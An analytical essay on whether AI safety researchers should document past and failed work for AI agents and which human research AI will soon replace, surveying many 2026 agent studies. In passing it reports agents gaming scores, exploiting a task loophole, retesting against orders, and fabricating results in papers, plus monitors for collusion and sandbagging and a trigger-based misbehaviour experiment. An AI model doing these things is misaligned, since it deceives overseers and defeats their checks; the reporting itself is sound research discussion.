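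An interviewer can ask Ruth about her work. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept and Kwa, 2023) is a written dialogue in which interviewers ask Kwa about his year at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organisation. They start with simple questions, such as when he was there, whom he worked with and on what problem. An AI system could ask Ruth the same questions and could read her code beforehand. An hour of this should bring out most of what she knows but has never been asked about. It is unlikely to bring out much of her skill, because researchers who study how experts make decisions often need weeks or months to work out what an expert is doing, according to the website Commoncog.

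### A model record

Ruth's page on the failed probe might look like this.

> From August to November 2023, I worked on a lie-detection probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to see if it could tell when the model was stating something it had grounds to think false. I used the middle layers of Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B. I told the model to lie on 600 questions and answer honestly on 600 others, then trained the probe to tell the two apart, in about 60 training runs. It was 94% correct on new questions about the same subjects but only 52% correct on other subjects, where guessing gives 50%. I am 95% sure the probe learned subjects instead of lies, because most of the lies were about medicine, most of the honest answers were about geography, and the probe also marked honest answers about medicine as lies. The training code works, but the dataset was bad. I don't know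 whether the idea works, because when I retrained the probe on a small balanced set it got 46 out of 80 right, which could be luck. I think there is a 40% chance that it works with good data. I abandoned the project after four months and about 500 hours. I didn't test on other subjects until week 11, and should have done it in week one. If I tried again, I would get a lie and an honest answer to every question, use at least ten subjects, and keep three of them back for testing. I would give up if the probe scored below 60% on those three. The code, questions and logs are in the shared repository, and a colleague has checked that the link opens.

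The most useful entry is probably the one that records which part failed. A reader who learned only that the probe hadn't worked would avoid the idea, though Ruth gives it a 40% chance of working. The entry on effort follows Collins's advice and includes the blunder.

She might need three hours for this page: 40 minutes to find the files, 50 to check the numbers against the logs, an hour to write, and half an hour to tidy the code and remove anything private. At that rate, she could finish about three pages in ten hours. If an AI agent found the files and wrote the draft, she might need only 45 minutes to correct it, and could finish about thirteen pages in the same time. If she had lost the logs, she would have to either spend a day rerunning experiments or leave the page without reliable numbers.

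### The argument for waiting

If AI can already cut three hours of work to 45 minutes for researchers with tidy files, it may soon do the same for everyone else. Ruth could therefore do research now and leave the records until an agent can produce them with little help. This is a good argument for waiting on anything safely on a disk, so she shouldn't spend this week putting five years of results into a standard format.

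Waiting works less well for what is only in Ruth's head. Suppose she would need three hours to write the page today and 45 minutes a year from now, but there is a 20% chance that by then she will have forgotten the important parts or left the field. These figures are guesses. If the page would save its readers *V* hours in total, writing it now is worth *V* − 3 hours, and waiting is worth 0.8 × (*V* − 0.75). Writing now is better only if *V* is more than 12. In the earlier example, Ruth's note was expected to save five hours, so between these two options she should wait.

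A better option is for her to spend ten minutes today recording a voice memo. The memo only has to cover what an agent couldn't find in the files, such as which part she thinks failed, how sure she is, and what she would try next. If that cuts the chance of losing the important parts from 20% to 5%, the memo is the best choice for any page worth between about 2 and 42 hours. Below that range she may as well wait, and above it she should write the full page today. This calculation leaves out the page's value to anyone who could have used it during the year, which would favour writing it sooner.

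Nobody can make a process record of work that is already over, so Ruth should turn on logging before her next project starts. She should also keep the raw files, including copies of any models she is allowed to store. Work can also be hard to understand without the people who did it. Kwa couldn't make sense of some benchmark code in a reasonable time while a collaborator was on holiday, and it would probably have been harder if the collaborator had left for good. If one of Ruth's colleagues is leaving next month, an hour spent interviewing that colleague is probably worth more than an hour on Ruth's own notes, which she can still write in January.

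## Whether records of past work help AI researchers

Reading everything Ruth writes may not improve an AI agent's research. Several groups tested something close to this in 2026 by giving some agents a record of earlier work, giving others less or nothing, and setting them all the same tasks. The agents with records usually made progress sooner, but their final results were often no better.

### The gap in published papers

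Liu and colleagues, who built the Live Research Manager, first measured how much papers leave out, using PaperBench, a set of 23 machine-learning papers for which experts have listed 8,921 requirements that a reproduction should meet. An AI judge compared each requirement with the text of the paper. The papers fully specified 45.4% of the requirements, partly specified 50.2% and omitted 4.4%. The gaps were mostly missing details, most often training settings, rather than whole subjects. Requirements about how to obtain the data had the lowest share fully specified, at 5.4%.

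Liu and colleagues also looked at the logs of 24,008 runs by AI agents on 228 tasks, and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost. That figure is a poor measure of waste, because a run counted as failed even if it fell just short of the task's reference score. Agents also failed mostly on the hardest tasks, which tend to cost more whether or not the agent succeeds. They fell short in 73.4% of runs on open-ended research tasks but in only 0.7% of runs on the simplest kind of task. Runs that rediscovered solutions other agents had already found used 14.4% of all tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). This is a better measure of repeated work, though it leaves out repeated dead ends.

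### Answering questions and reproducing results

In their first test, Liu and colleagues asked AI agents 450 questions about the 23 papers and about seven tasks from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. Some agents had a structured record of the work, while the others had the paper and any published code, as readers normally do. The RE-Bench tasks had no papers, so an AI system wrote one for each, describing the official solution. Agents with the record scored 93.7% overall, against 72.4% for the others.

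| Subject of the questions | Number | With the record | With paper and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and results | 300 | 95.6% | 80.8% |
| Settings and other details | 115 | 92.6% | 67.8% |
| Failed attempts | 35 | 81.4% | 15.7% |

The large gap on failed attempts was almost inevitable, because only the record covered the failures and the comparison agents had almost nowhere to find the answers. The result mainly shows that an agent can find a failure about four times in five when the record contains it. The gap on details has a milder version of the same problem, because the AI system that compiled the records drew on the experts' lists of requirements, which often include settings missing from the papers. The fairest comparison is probably on the 230 questions that an agent could answer from a published paper alone. On those, agents scored 96.7% with the record and 89.8% with the paper,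 so better organisation seems to add about seven percentage points.

The second test asked agents to reproduce results from 15 of the papers. Agents with the record met 64.4% of the experts' requirements and those with the paper and code met 57.4%, with harder tasks counting for more. The gap grew from about five points on easy tasks to more than eight on hard ones, where missing settings matter most. But an AI judge marked the reproductions against the experts' requirements, and the records drew on those same requirements, so agents with a record may have had a better idea of what would earn marks. The advantage also varied a lot between papers. Liu and colleagues report that the record did worse on two papers, although the scores they list show it at least five points behind on three.

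Both tests are mostly about settings and data. They give Ruth a reason to finish documenting her published work, but little information about the failed probe.

### A head start on five tasks

The third test dealt with failures directly. On each of five RE-Bench tasks, two agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 started from the official solution and had eight hours and $50 to improve on it. One read an AI-written paper about that solution, while the other read a record that also covered earlier AI agents' attempts, including dead ends and partial successes. Liu and colleagues removed every earlier attempt that had beaten the official solution, so neither agent could copy a better answer.

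The agent with the failure record made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks and finished ahead on three. The biggest difference was on a task to get an old model, GPT-3.5, to solve 165 programming problems. Earlier agents had made little progress by changing the prompts, and the record described this as a dead end. One had tried writing solutions by hand, which the record described as promising. The agent that read the record began writing solutions by hand after about ten minutes and had solved 78 problems after four and a half hours. The other agent spent more than six hours, mostly on prompts, and solved 39. It then began writing solutions by hand too, and finished with 68. Both agents were arguably exploiting a loophole, since the point was to get GPT-3.5 to solve the problems, and the record helped one of them find the loophole six hours earlier.

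Another task was to repair a language model after someone had scrambled the table that represents its vocabulary. The record listed working out the original order as a dead end, and the agent that read it never tried. The other agent tried after 19 minutes, gave up, and tried again more than five hours later. In the third task, training a small chatbot, an automatic judge sometimes picked blank answers as the best. Both agents ran into this problem, but the one with the record already had a filter for removing blank answers.

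### Two tasks where the lead disappeared

On the other two tasks, the agent without the failure record caught up and won.

One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip that calculates a kind of running total over 100 million numbers. The agent with the record got its first good score after 11 minutes, while the other took 37 minutes to score at all. The agent without the record then noticed that every input lay between −10 and 9, so it could store each number in a quarter of the space. This idea, which wasn't in the record, made its program much faster. The agent with the record briefly considered the idea once but never tried it. It kept the design recommended in the record and spent much of its remaining time on bugs.

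The last task was to train a model to fill in missing words without using several standard components. The agent without the failure record chose one design in the first half hour and improved it for the rest of the eight hours. The agent with the record tried the alternatives it listed, and none of them beat the simple design. It finished with a score of 1.02, against 0.69 for the other agent (lower is better).

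Liu and colleagues also ran these two tasks with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and this time the record helped on both. The scores were 0.27 with the record and 0.64 without it on the first task, and 0.73 and 1.03 on the second. With the record, the newer model did worse on the second task than the older one. Liu and colleagues explain that the older model couldn't pursue every suggestion, so it took the best one and kept working on it, while the newer model pursued them all because it could.

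Each condition had only one run, so luck could account for any of these results. The software also kept reminding agents to return to the folders that held the failures, which only one of the two agents had. Those reminders may have exaggerated both the head start and the reluctance to depart from the record. Still, the logs record what each agent did and when, so the explanation is more credible than it would be from the scores alone.

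### Whether stronger models gain less

A larger study, *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It tested five AI models on series of related problems, such as forecasting electricity use from different datasets, with 30 minutes allowed for most problems. One copy of each model kept its conversation, code and results from one problem to the next, while another started afresh each time. The comparison covered 32 problems per model, excluding the first in each series.

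A quarter of the way through the time, the copies with experience led by 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. The lead fell to 15.7 points at half time and 6.5 at three-quarters, and only 1.2 remained at the deadline. Much of the early lead came from having a working solution sooner, because an agent scored zero until it had one. The final solutions differed much less:

| Model | Final score when starting afresh | Change with experience |
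|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 |

Only the weakest model clearly benefited from having a record. It gained a lot and the two strongest models lost a little, as one would expect if stronger models need a record less. But when Qin and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons for GPT-5.6-Sol, the change in its final score varied by up to 0.75 points, so the four small changes may all be noise.

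Qin and colleagues also tested notes separately from old code and conversations. Agents wrote cards summarising what they had learned, the evidence for it, their confidence in it and when it might fail. New agents then received relevant cards, cards from unrelated problems, or no cards. On the four forecasting problems in this test, relevant cards improved Sonnet 4.6's final score by 14.7 points compared with no cards, and unrelated cards improved it by 14.9. GPT-5.4 gained 5.0 points from relevant cards and 4.8 from unrelated ones. The other two models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, gained almost nothing from relevant cards.

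Unrelated notes helped as much as relevant ones, which is odd. Some of the unrelated notes came from other forecasting problems, so they may have contained generally useful advice. With only four problems, the result could also be chance. Either way, comparing notes with no notes can't show that the notes' specific content mattered, and most of the other experiments have this weakness.

In one case the relevant cards seem to have led to a worse forecast. They described a similar set of energy data and the best method found so far. Sonnet 4.6 used that method and had a working forecast after 9 minutes, while a copy given unrelated cards took 21 minutes. But the slower copy explored more widely and made a better forecast, with an error of 0.543 instead of 0.588. A copy with no cards did slightly better, at 0.538.

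### Writing for a much stronger reader

Ruth may be writing for an AI system far more capable than any of these. If a record mainly gives its reader a head start, it will probably be less useful to a system that can redo the work in minutes.

Some parts of a record should stay useful longer than others. For example, an agent that reuses Ruth's dataset needs to know about its flaw, however capable the agent is. Her plan for a second attempt depends more on what she could do in 2023, working alone with small models. A much better AI researcher might find a way to detect lies without a probe, and her plan could distract it from looking for one. The list of alternative designs in the missing-words task went out of date in the same way, within one version of the same model.

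Two tasks and two neighbouring models are limited evidence for this conclusion. A reader strong enough to find a better route may also be better at ignoring poor advice. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol lost less than a point on average from keeping their experience, which suggests that a record is more likely to be useless to a strong reader than seriously harmful.

### Explaining why an attempt failed

The records in these experiments mixed failures with successes, code and general advice. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, tried to isolate the failures. After an agent failed at a task, a second agent, the curator, wrote a short record of what the first had tried, why it hadn't worked and what to do instead. A fresh agent then had to accept or reject the record and give a reason before trying the same task.

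Wang used 38 scientific coding tasks that a program could mark. The results appear as percentages, but with 38 tasks it is easy to work out how many the agents solved:

| What the agent had | Pass rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 31.6% | 12 |
| Fresh attempt with no record | 31.6% | 12 |
| Fresh attempt with a record of one failure | 36.8% | 14 |
| Three attempts, with the code and errors from earlier ones | 44.7% | 17 |
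| A further attempt with a record of three failures | 47.4% | 18 |

With one record, the agent therefore solved two more tasks than it did by simply trying again. With a record of three failures, it solved one more task than it did with its raw errors, but it also had an extra attempt. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The records were much shorter than the raw errors, but the curator also used tokens. Including the curator and the extra attempt, the method using a record of three failures took about 101,000 tokens on a typical task, compared with 56,000 for three attempts with raw errors.

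One of the tasks does show how a record can help. The agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. It built a neural network, which ran out of time. The raw errors led the agent only to adjust its original idea, first with different training settings and then with a smaller network, and both attempts also ran out of time. The curator looked at all three attempts and concluded that this kind of network was too slow for the machine. It suggested a simple linear regression, and the next agent passed.

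Wang's second experiment used equations describing how different kinds of waves interact. Agents first produced 43 records of failures and 15 of successes by working on related problems. New agents then had up to three rounds on each of three new problems. They solved none of the problems with no records, one with the records of successes, and all three with the records of failures. Adding the records of successes to those of failures made no difference.

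Wang's explanation is that a method that works on one set of equations often fails on another, and an agent can learn where from a failure record. That may be right, but the failure records also contained successes. One gave the amount of smoothing needed to keep a simulation stable. According to the agent that used it, this amount had already worked on exactly the same starting wave as in the new problem, so the record contained much of the answer as well as a warning. There were also almost three times as many failure records as success records. The experiment supports keeping detailed records, but not the idea that failures are more useful than successes.

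Wang then gave 30 of the records, 20 of them failures, to agents working on a different wave system. These agents solved two of four problems, while agents without records solved none. On one of the problems they failed, the records led them to use a method that suited the old equations but not the new ones. Agents with 21 records from a more closely related system solved three.

A record that gives the wrong cause of a failure may be useless. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested agents on visual puzzles on a screen and let them retry levels after reaching a position from which they couldn't win. None of 126 retries succeeded, whatever the agents remembered, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end. In all 24 summaries they wrote of their failures, the agents blamed problems such as a click that hadn't registered, and never mentioned the real cause, which was that the free spaces had run out.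 The levels may have been too hard for these agents, but an agent that thinks its click failed has no reason to change its plan.

Agents can also ignore a correct diagnosis. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), the instructions included a warning that training for 100 passes through the data had failed and an order not to test it again. The agents tested it at least six times across several runs, reasoning that the circumstances had changed. This habit is hard to correct because sometimes the circumstances really have changed. Ruth, for example, hopes that someone will retry her probe with better data.

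Two other studies give modest support for recording failures. *MetaShare* (2026) added failure records to a memory that had held only successes, and its agents' median accuracy at a paper-reviewing task rose from 0.69 to 0.73 over five pairs of runs. The system used the same data to choose its best version, so the accuracy is probably somewhat too high. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) found that the lessons agents draw from a failed run depend on how they interpret it, and recommends keeping the evidence so that later agents can check those lessons. This is another reason for Ruth to keep her logs.

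### Failed proofs in many-agent systems

Some AI systems for mathematics already record their own failed attempts. *STELLAR COLOSSEUM* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which many agents propose ways to prove a theorem, sometimes more than a hundred at a time, and other agents look for flaws. Most proposals fail this review. A curator agent goes through the proposals and saves anything useful in a shared directory. For a failed approach, it records exactly where the argument broke down and under what conditions a variation might still work. If the system completes a proof and then rejects it, it passes the whole draft to the next round with the objections attached.

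Lin and colleagues tried the system on the question of how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's long-standing conjecture about this earlier in 2026. Without internet access, the Google system worked through 15 rounds of exploration, carrying its failed attempts and partial results forward, and produced a 22-page draft with the same central approach as OpenAI's proof. But Lin and colleagues don't report a run without the shared directory, so nobody can tell how much the failure records contributed.

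Lin and colleagues mention two systems that take different approaches. Danus builds up a shared collection of claims that a verifier has approved. In Station, agents publish an internal literature for later generations of agents to extend.

Systems like these also reduce the value of Ruth's notes. If each agent has a 1% chance of repeating the mistake with the probe, her three-hour note on it is worth writing once there are at least 61 agents, provided they leave no notes for one another. If they share a directory, the first one to fail can warn the rest, so the note saves at most the five hours that one agent would lose, however many agents there are. It is then worth writing only if the chance that at least one of them would fail is above 60%, which takes 92 agents. The note would save more time if several companies were working on lie detection, since their agents probably wouldn't share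 a directory and each company could make the same mistake once.

### Human records and alignment theory

None of these experiments tested failure records like Ruth's. The failures came from AI agents, and AI systems wrote them up. AI-written records of AI failures may be especially useful to AI readers, because a model is likely to make the same mistakes as a similar earlier model. An AI system might never make Ruth's mistakes. But she spent four months on the probe, and may understand why it failed better than an agent understands the failure of a forecast it spent half an hour on.

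The tasks that tested failure records also had automatic scores. An agent can often find out from these within minutes that an idea has failed, so a warning saves it only those minutes. In much of alignment research an agent might never find out, which could make a good warning far more valuable and a wrong one much harder to catch. Open-ended research may also need new approaches, which a list of failures doesn't necessarily help agents find. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents could do the engineering and proposed sensible first hypotheses, but they struggled to find new approaches once the evidence went against them.

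None of the tasks involved alignment theory, such as working out what should count as deception by a model. No study gave agents a researcher's reasons for choosing one agenda over another, so there is no experimental evidence on whether Ruth should write down why she works on monitoring.

Testing her page on the probe would be fairly easy. Someone could give it to several agents, give others a page of the same length about an unrelated project, give the rest nothing, and ask them all to build a lie detector that works on new subjects. A similar test of her reasons for working on monitoring would need experienced researchers to judge the agents' proposals.

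## What new human results are worth as AI takes over research

Instead of writing up her old probe, Ruth could spend the next 500 hours building a lie detector that works. Suppose she would finish in June 2027, and an AI system would build an equally good one that December for a few hundred dollars. Her work would give the world the detector six months sooner but make no difference after December.

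The replacement argument is that if AI will soon reach a result cheaply, the only benefit of a person reaching it now is having it sooner. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2024) concluded that "the only things that matter" are those that need to get done before AGI, which he defined as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022.

At the time, he expected AGI by the end of 2027. In February 2026 he moved his median estimate to the end of 2029 but stood by his advice. More recently, Jurkovic has written that AI will probably automate much of AI research in 2027. Changes like these matter a lot to Ruth, because if the rival detector arrives at the end of 2029 instead of the end of 2027, her 500 hours of work gain two and a half years instead of six months.

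The argument also assumes that somebody will ask a capable AI system for a lie detector, that the detector will work, and that somebody will be able to tell that it works. If any of these assumptions is wrong, nothing replaces Ruth's result in December 2027, even if an AI system could have produced a replacement.

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses the common claim that work done now is marginal because most of the important safety work will happen at "crunch time". The author suspects that people who say this lack ideas, but grants that the claim has some logic. Whether it holds depends partly on whether AI adds to human work or multiplies it. Suppose people produce 100 units of alignment research before the handoff and AI produces 10,000 afterwards. If the two add up, doubling the human work raises the total by about 1%. If AI instead multiplies the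 human work by 100, doubling the human work doubles the total. Another accuracy figure for a lie detector would probably only add to the total, but a better definition of lying might have a multiplicative effect if AI researchers would build on it and wouldn't have found it themselves.

### Results that people need before then

Getting a result six months sooner can be worth a lot. People already rely on AI systems, and a company that ran Ruth's detector from June to December might catch a model deceiving its users. It would also have the detector while AI was taking over research, when an undetected lie could do unusual damage.

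Jurkovic thought the main reason to do safety research before automation was to control the AI agents that would continue it. People can't safely leave this job to the agents, because that would require trusting them first. Hobbhahn's *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* makes this argument in more detail. Before a company uses one model to monitor another, it needs tests of whether the monitor would collude with the model it watches or is "sandbagging", meaning deliberately doing badly on tests. Hobbhahn wants these tests ready before a new model arrives, so that the company can run them at once and put the model to work on safety. He expects AI to make nearly all of this preparation obsolete eventually, but by then the preparation will have helped make several generations of models safer.

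He also lists work that smarter AI can't speed up much. Improving a data centre's physical security or changing how a company's staff behave can take months or years. A safety method that needs a large training run may have to wait until managers agree to give up the computing power. Starting early helps with all of these, however good AI gets at research.

For a researcher outside the big companies, the main problem is getting a company to use the work. Jurkovic advises outsiders to multiply the importance of their research by the probability that a company will implement it, and suggests asking whether anyone would share it in the company's Slack. If a company takes five months to notice Ruth's detector and AI replaces it after six, the detector is useful for only one month. Jurkovic's more recent list of promising technical work for outsiders is mostly work that would inform decisions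 people have to make soon. It includes measuring how far AI has automated AI research, and investigating incidents and signs of misalignment inside the companies. The timing of such work matters, because even a perfect report on whether to pause in 2027 would be no use if it were finished in 2029.

People sometimes object that research on today's models won't matter because the dangerous ones will be too different. Greenblatt (2025), in *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety*, mostly agrees but gives two reasons why models about as capable as those of early 2025 could remain important.

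The first is trust, because developers may be unable to build much stronger models that they are confident aren't secretly working against them. If so, they would have to use weaker models as monitors and as the honest baseline in experiments on detecting dishonest models. Greenblatt expects the best trusted models to be a lot more capable than that, but finds it plausible that they won't be, especially if AI advances quickly.

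The second is computing power. Once AI does the labour, experiments may become the bottleneck, and experiments on small models need less computing. Suppose an experiment needs a million runs of a frontier model, and an AI researcher uses another 1,000 runs' worth of computing to set it up. Greenblatt would use ten times as much computing on the setup to find an equally informative experiment on a model that needs a hundredth as much computing per run. The total would fall from about a million frontier-model runs to the equivalent of 20,000. If he is right, a good set of test questions for small models could stay in use long after those models have stopped being impressive.

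### Projects worth postponing

Ruth can also do the same project later with better tools. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests writing a proposal for any project that needs six months to a year of heavy engineering, then working on something else until AI agents can carry it out. Finishing ten small projects in six months and then the big one in another two months may be better than spending seven months on the big one alone.

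An alignment researcher who reviewed their own 2024 papers judged that half of them were mistimed. One 56-page paper tested whether AI forecasters contradict themselves. No AI forecasters were good enough to need the test yet, so 15 pages might have been enough. The researcher proposed assuming that coding time halves every year and, before starting a big project, writing down why it has to happen this year rather than in two years, when the coding would take a quarter of the time.

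If 300 of Ruth's 500 hours are coding, this rule implies that waiting two years would save her 225 hours. The rule is from early 2025 and may now be too cautious. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher estimates that 6 to 12 months of improvements to tools, without better models, could make the work three to five times faster than it had been a year earlier.

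Some engineering is still worth doing now. A researcher who finds a security flaw should report it before somebody exploits it. Shared tools can also justify the effort. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* gives the example of the UK AI Security Institute's ControlArena, which other projects build on. Ruth's detector would be worth building now if a company wanted it this year, but not if she only wanted to know whether the idea works.

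### When there is a score to improve

The value of new human results depends on what AI can already do. The best argument that AI could replace human researchers comes from Anthropic's August 2026 study, in which Chen and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. Existing public tests could measure all ten.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics chip, and checked the score. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. It was averaged over three to five tests, and a method had to improve results on every test to get any credit. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a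 test they had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues then tried on models up to 4.7 times larger kept their advantage.

The 28 human researchers had at least a year of experience in AI safety and had each written a paper on one of the failures. They spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures and produced 30 in all. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. However, the people never saw a score, so they couldn't improve their ideas. Each failure also had only about four human ideas, compared with roughly 150 scored methods from the agents, and the best of 150 noisy scores is likely to be partly lucky. The result shows that AI can search very quickly where there is a score, but not that its first idea is better than a person's.

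The agents also relied heavily on human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a technique from a 2023 paper. They refined published techniques much more than they invented new ones, so people who tune existing techniques are easier to replace than people who come up with new ones.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65%, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. In the main experiment, a monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The winning methods also made every small model somewhat worse at following instructions, though the declines were too small to count as real under the study's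 checks.

Opus 4.8 is no longer among the strongest models, so these results probably understate what AI can do now. They also make further human work on Ruth's detector look less valuable, because the detector can be scored too, by its accuracy on subjects it wasn't trained on. If she wrote down her test and handed over a balanced dataset, agents could probably do most of the remaining work today. They would have more trouble finding out whether a model that lies because Ruth told it to resembles one that lies for its own reasons, which the score doesn't measure.

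### When the question is open

According to *LLMs for Alignment Research*, language models in 2024 were useful for programming but produced "garbage" on technical AI safety. They have improved a lot since then, but they still do much worse on tasks where nobody gives them a score.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test using two machine-learning papers that weren't yet public. An agent running Opus 4.8 received the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

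The two agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. They then tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. In dozens of rounds, AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections the authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

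Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, went wrong in nearly all the same ways, so the choice of model and software probably wasn't the main problem.

A larger test came out in October. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas for following up their own papers. The scientists supplied 15, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents received the original papers, code and data, along with the conditions, and had no time limit.

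None of their 135 papers met all the conditions. An AI judge also found that 114 failed a check of basic integrity, usually because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that didn't match its own logs. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. None of the other six agents' papers passed. The marking was strict, since a paper failed if it failed on any one item. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, so it graded its own papers too.

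The gap between OpenAI's two models suggests fast progress. OpenAI began releasing the newer one, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, after the two case studies had appeared (Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026). Newer models might well avoid some of the failures in those studies, especially dishonest or careless reporting. But GPT-6 Astra didn't fully satisfy any of the scientists either, so results that depend on redesigning a study after it goes wrong still seem fairly safe from replacement.

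### Choosing what to try

AI has made much less visible progress in judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which somebody had a confident preference and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They then asked AI models which proposal in each pair the researchers had preferred.

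Random guessing would score 50%. Claude Fable 5 did best with 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers who hadn't set the labels. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance. The margin of error for each model was about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests doesn't seem to imply good research judgement.

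A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the models had done little thinking and couldn't search the web. More effort might change both results. The researchers' preferences are also an unreliable standard, because they agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions and without the filters for confidence and large differences. If a model fails to predict those preferences, it may have poor judgement, or its choices may differ on questions where the researchers themselves disagree.

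Roytburg and Shi tested something closer to everyday research in *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* (2026). They took four recent safety papers, hid everything except the main finding, and asked seven models to guess which other experiments the papers contained. Each model could make up to 64 guesses at a time. Together, the models guessed all eight hidden experiments in one paper, ten of twelve in another, seven of nine in a third, and only two of seven in the last.

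That last paper was about models that misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data. In the experiment shown to the models, researchers had trained another model on harmless recipes mixed with recipes for poisonous fish. It behaved well in ordinary tests but gave harmful answers when a question mentioned fish or the sea. Five of the hidden experiments applied this idea to "inoculation prompting", in which developers explicitly ask for bad behaviour during training so that the model won't show it when not asked. None of the tested models made this connection. When Roytburg and Shi revealed one of the five experiments, the models sometimes found the next most obvious one, but they never found the two deepest.

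The connection was valuable because it cast doubt on a safety technique, and an AI system that never thought of it would not have raised that doubt. But a paper is only one of many good ways to follow up a finding, and some of the models' other suggestions were sensible. A commenter who was building a similar test also distrusted the results and worried about the small samples. The post had said that two models remembered a paper published after their training ended, which Roytburg then corrected. There was no sign that newer models did better, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat Fable 5 on all four papers.

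### Research as training for judges

Ruth might have a reason to build the detector even if she knew AI would replace it. After 500 hours of trying to catch models lying, she would probably be better at spotting what is wrong with a lie detector built by an AI system. Hobbhahn expects automated researchers to produce thousands of proposals, some of which may be designed to game whatever measure people use to choose between them. Someone who hasn't already thought hard about how to judge such work will have very little time to learn.

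The two graded papers are a small example. The authors were confident in their verdicts because they had spent months on the same questions. But AI reviewers also found many of the faults, so a person's judgement is most useful where AI reviewers miss something or an agent doesn't act on their criticism.

None of these studies compared ways of learning to judge research. Ruth might learn more by spending 500 hours checking AI-written lie detectors than by building one. The low agreement in *TASTE* also suggests that researchers may become more confident with experience without becoming much more reliable. If she does research partly for practice, she should choose questions where she can later find out whether she was right.

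### Which results AI will replace first

Carlsmith orders research by how easily people can check it. The easiest kind, which he calls "number-go-up" research, has a clear score. Normal science, which includes empirical alignment research, is harder to check. Conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal proof help much, is the hardest. His examples of conceptual research outside alignment are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

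The studies fit this order fairly well. Agents beat the human ideas where Chen and colleagues gave them a score, but failed at open-ended studies that resemble normal science. *TASTE* tests a judgement that is mostly conceptual, and models did barely better than guessing on it. The order may last for a while, because developers can train AI to produce results that are easy to check.

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that normal science also depends on conceptual thinking. The commenter had found two published figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds, and concluded that one experiment was measuring something else. Repeating both experiments would never have revealed this. Carlsmith replied that his categories are about how people check a claim, not how they think of it, and that the commenter's conclusion could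 be tested. The commenter answered that you can check a missing idea that an AI system points out, but not its claim that nothing is missing.

Ruth's first probe had this problem. It scored 94% but measured subjects instead of lies. A person who notices that a popular test measures the wrong thing may save thousands of AI researchers from trying to raise their scores on it. That finding could be worth far more than another method that scores well on the test.

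One forecaster predicted which research areas AI would speed up tenfold first, covering five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, the work that makes AI more powerful. The forecaster scored each area out of ten on seven factors, averaging personal ratings with those of three AI models. The forecaster gave most weight to the quality of feedback and to whether progress depends on labour rather than computing power.

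| Research area | Type | Ease of speeding up |
|---|---|---|
| Software that lets models act as agents | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Producing and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control (limiting the harm that an untrustworthy model can do) | Safety | 5.78 |
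| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 |
| Pre-training methods | Capabilities | 5.37 |
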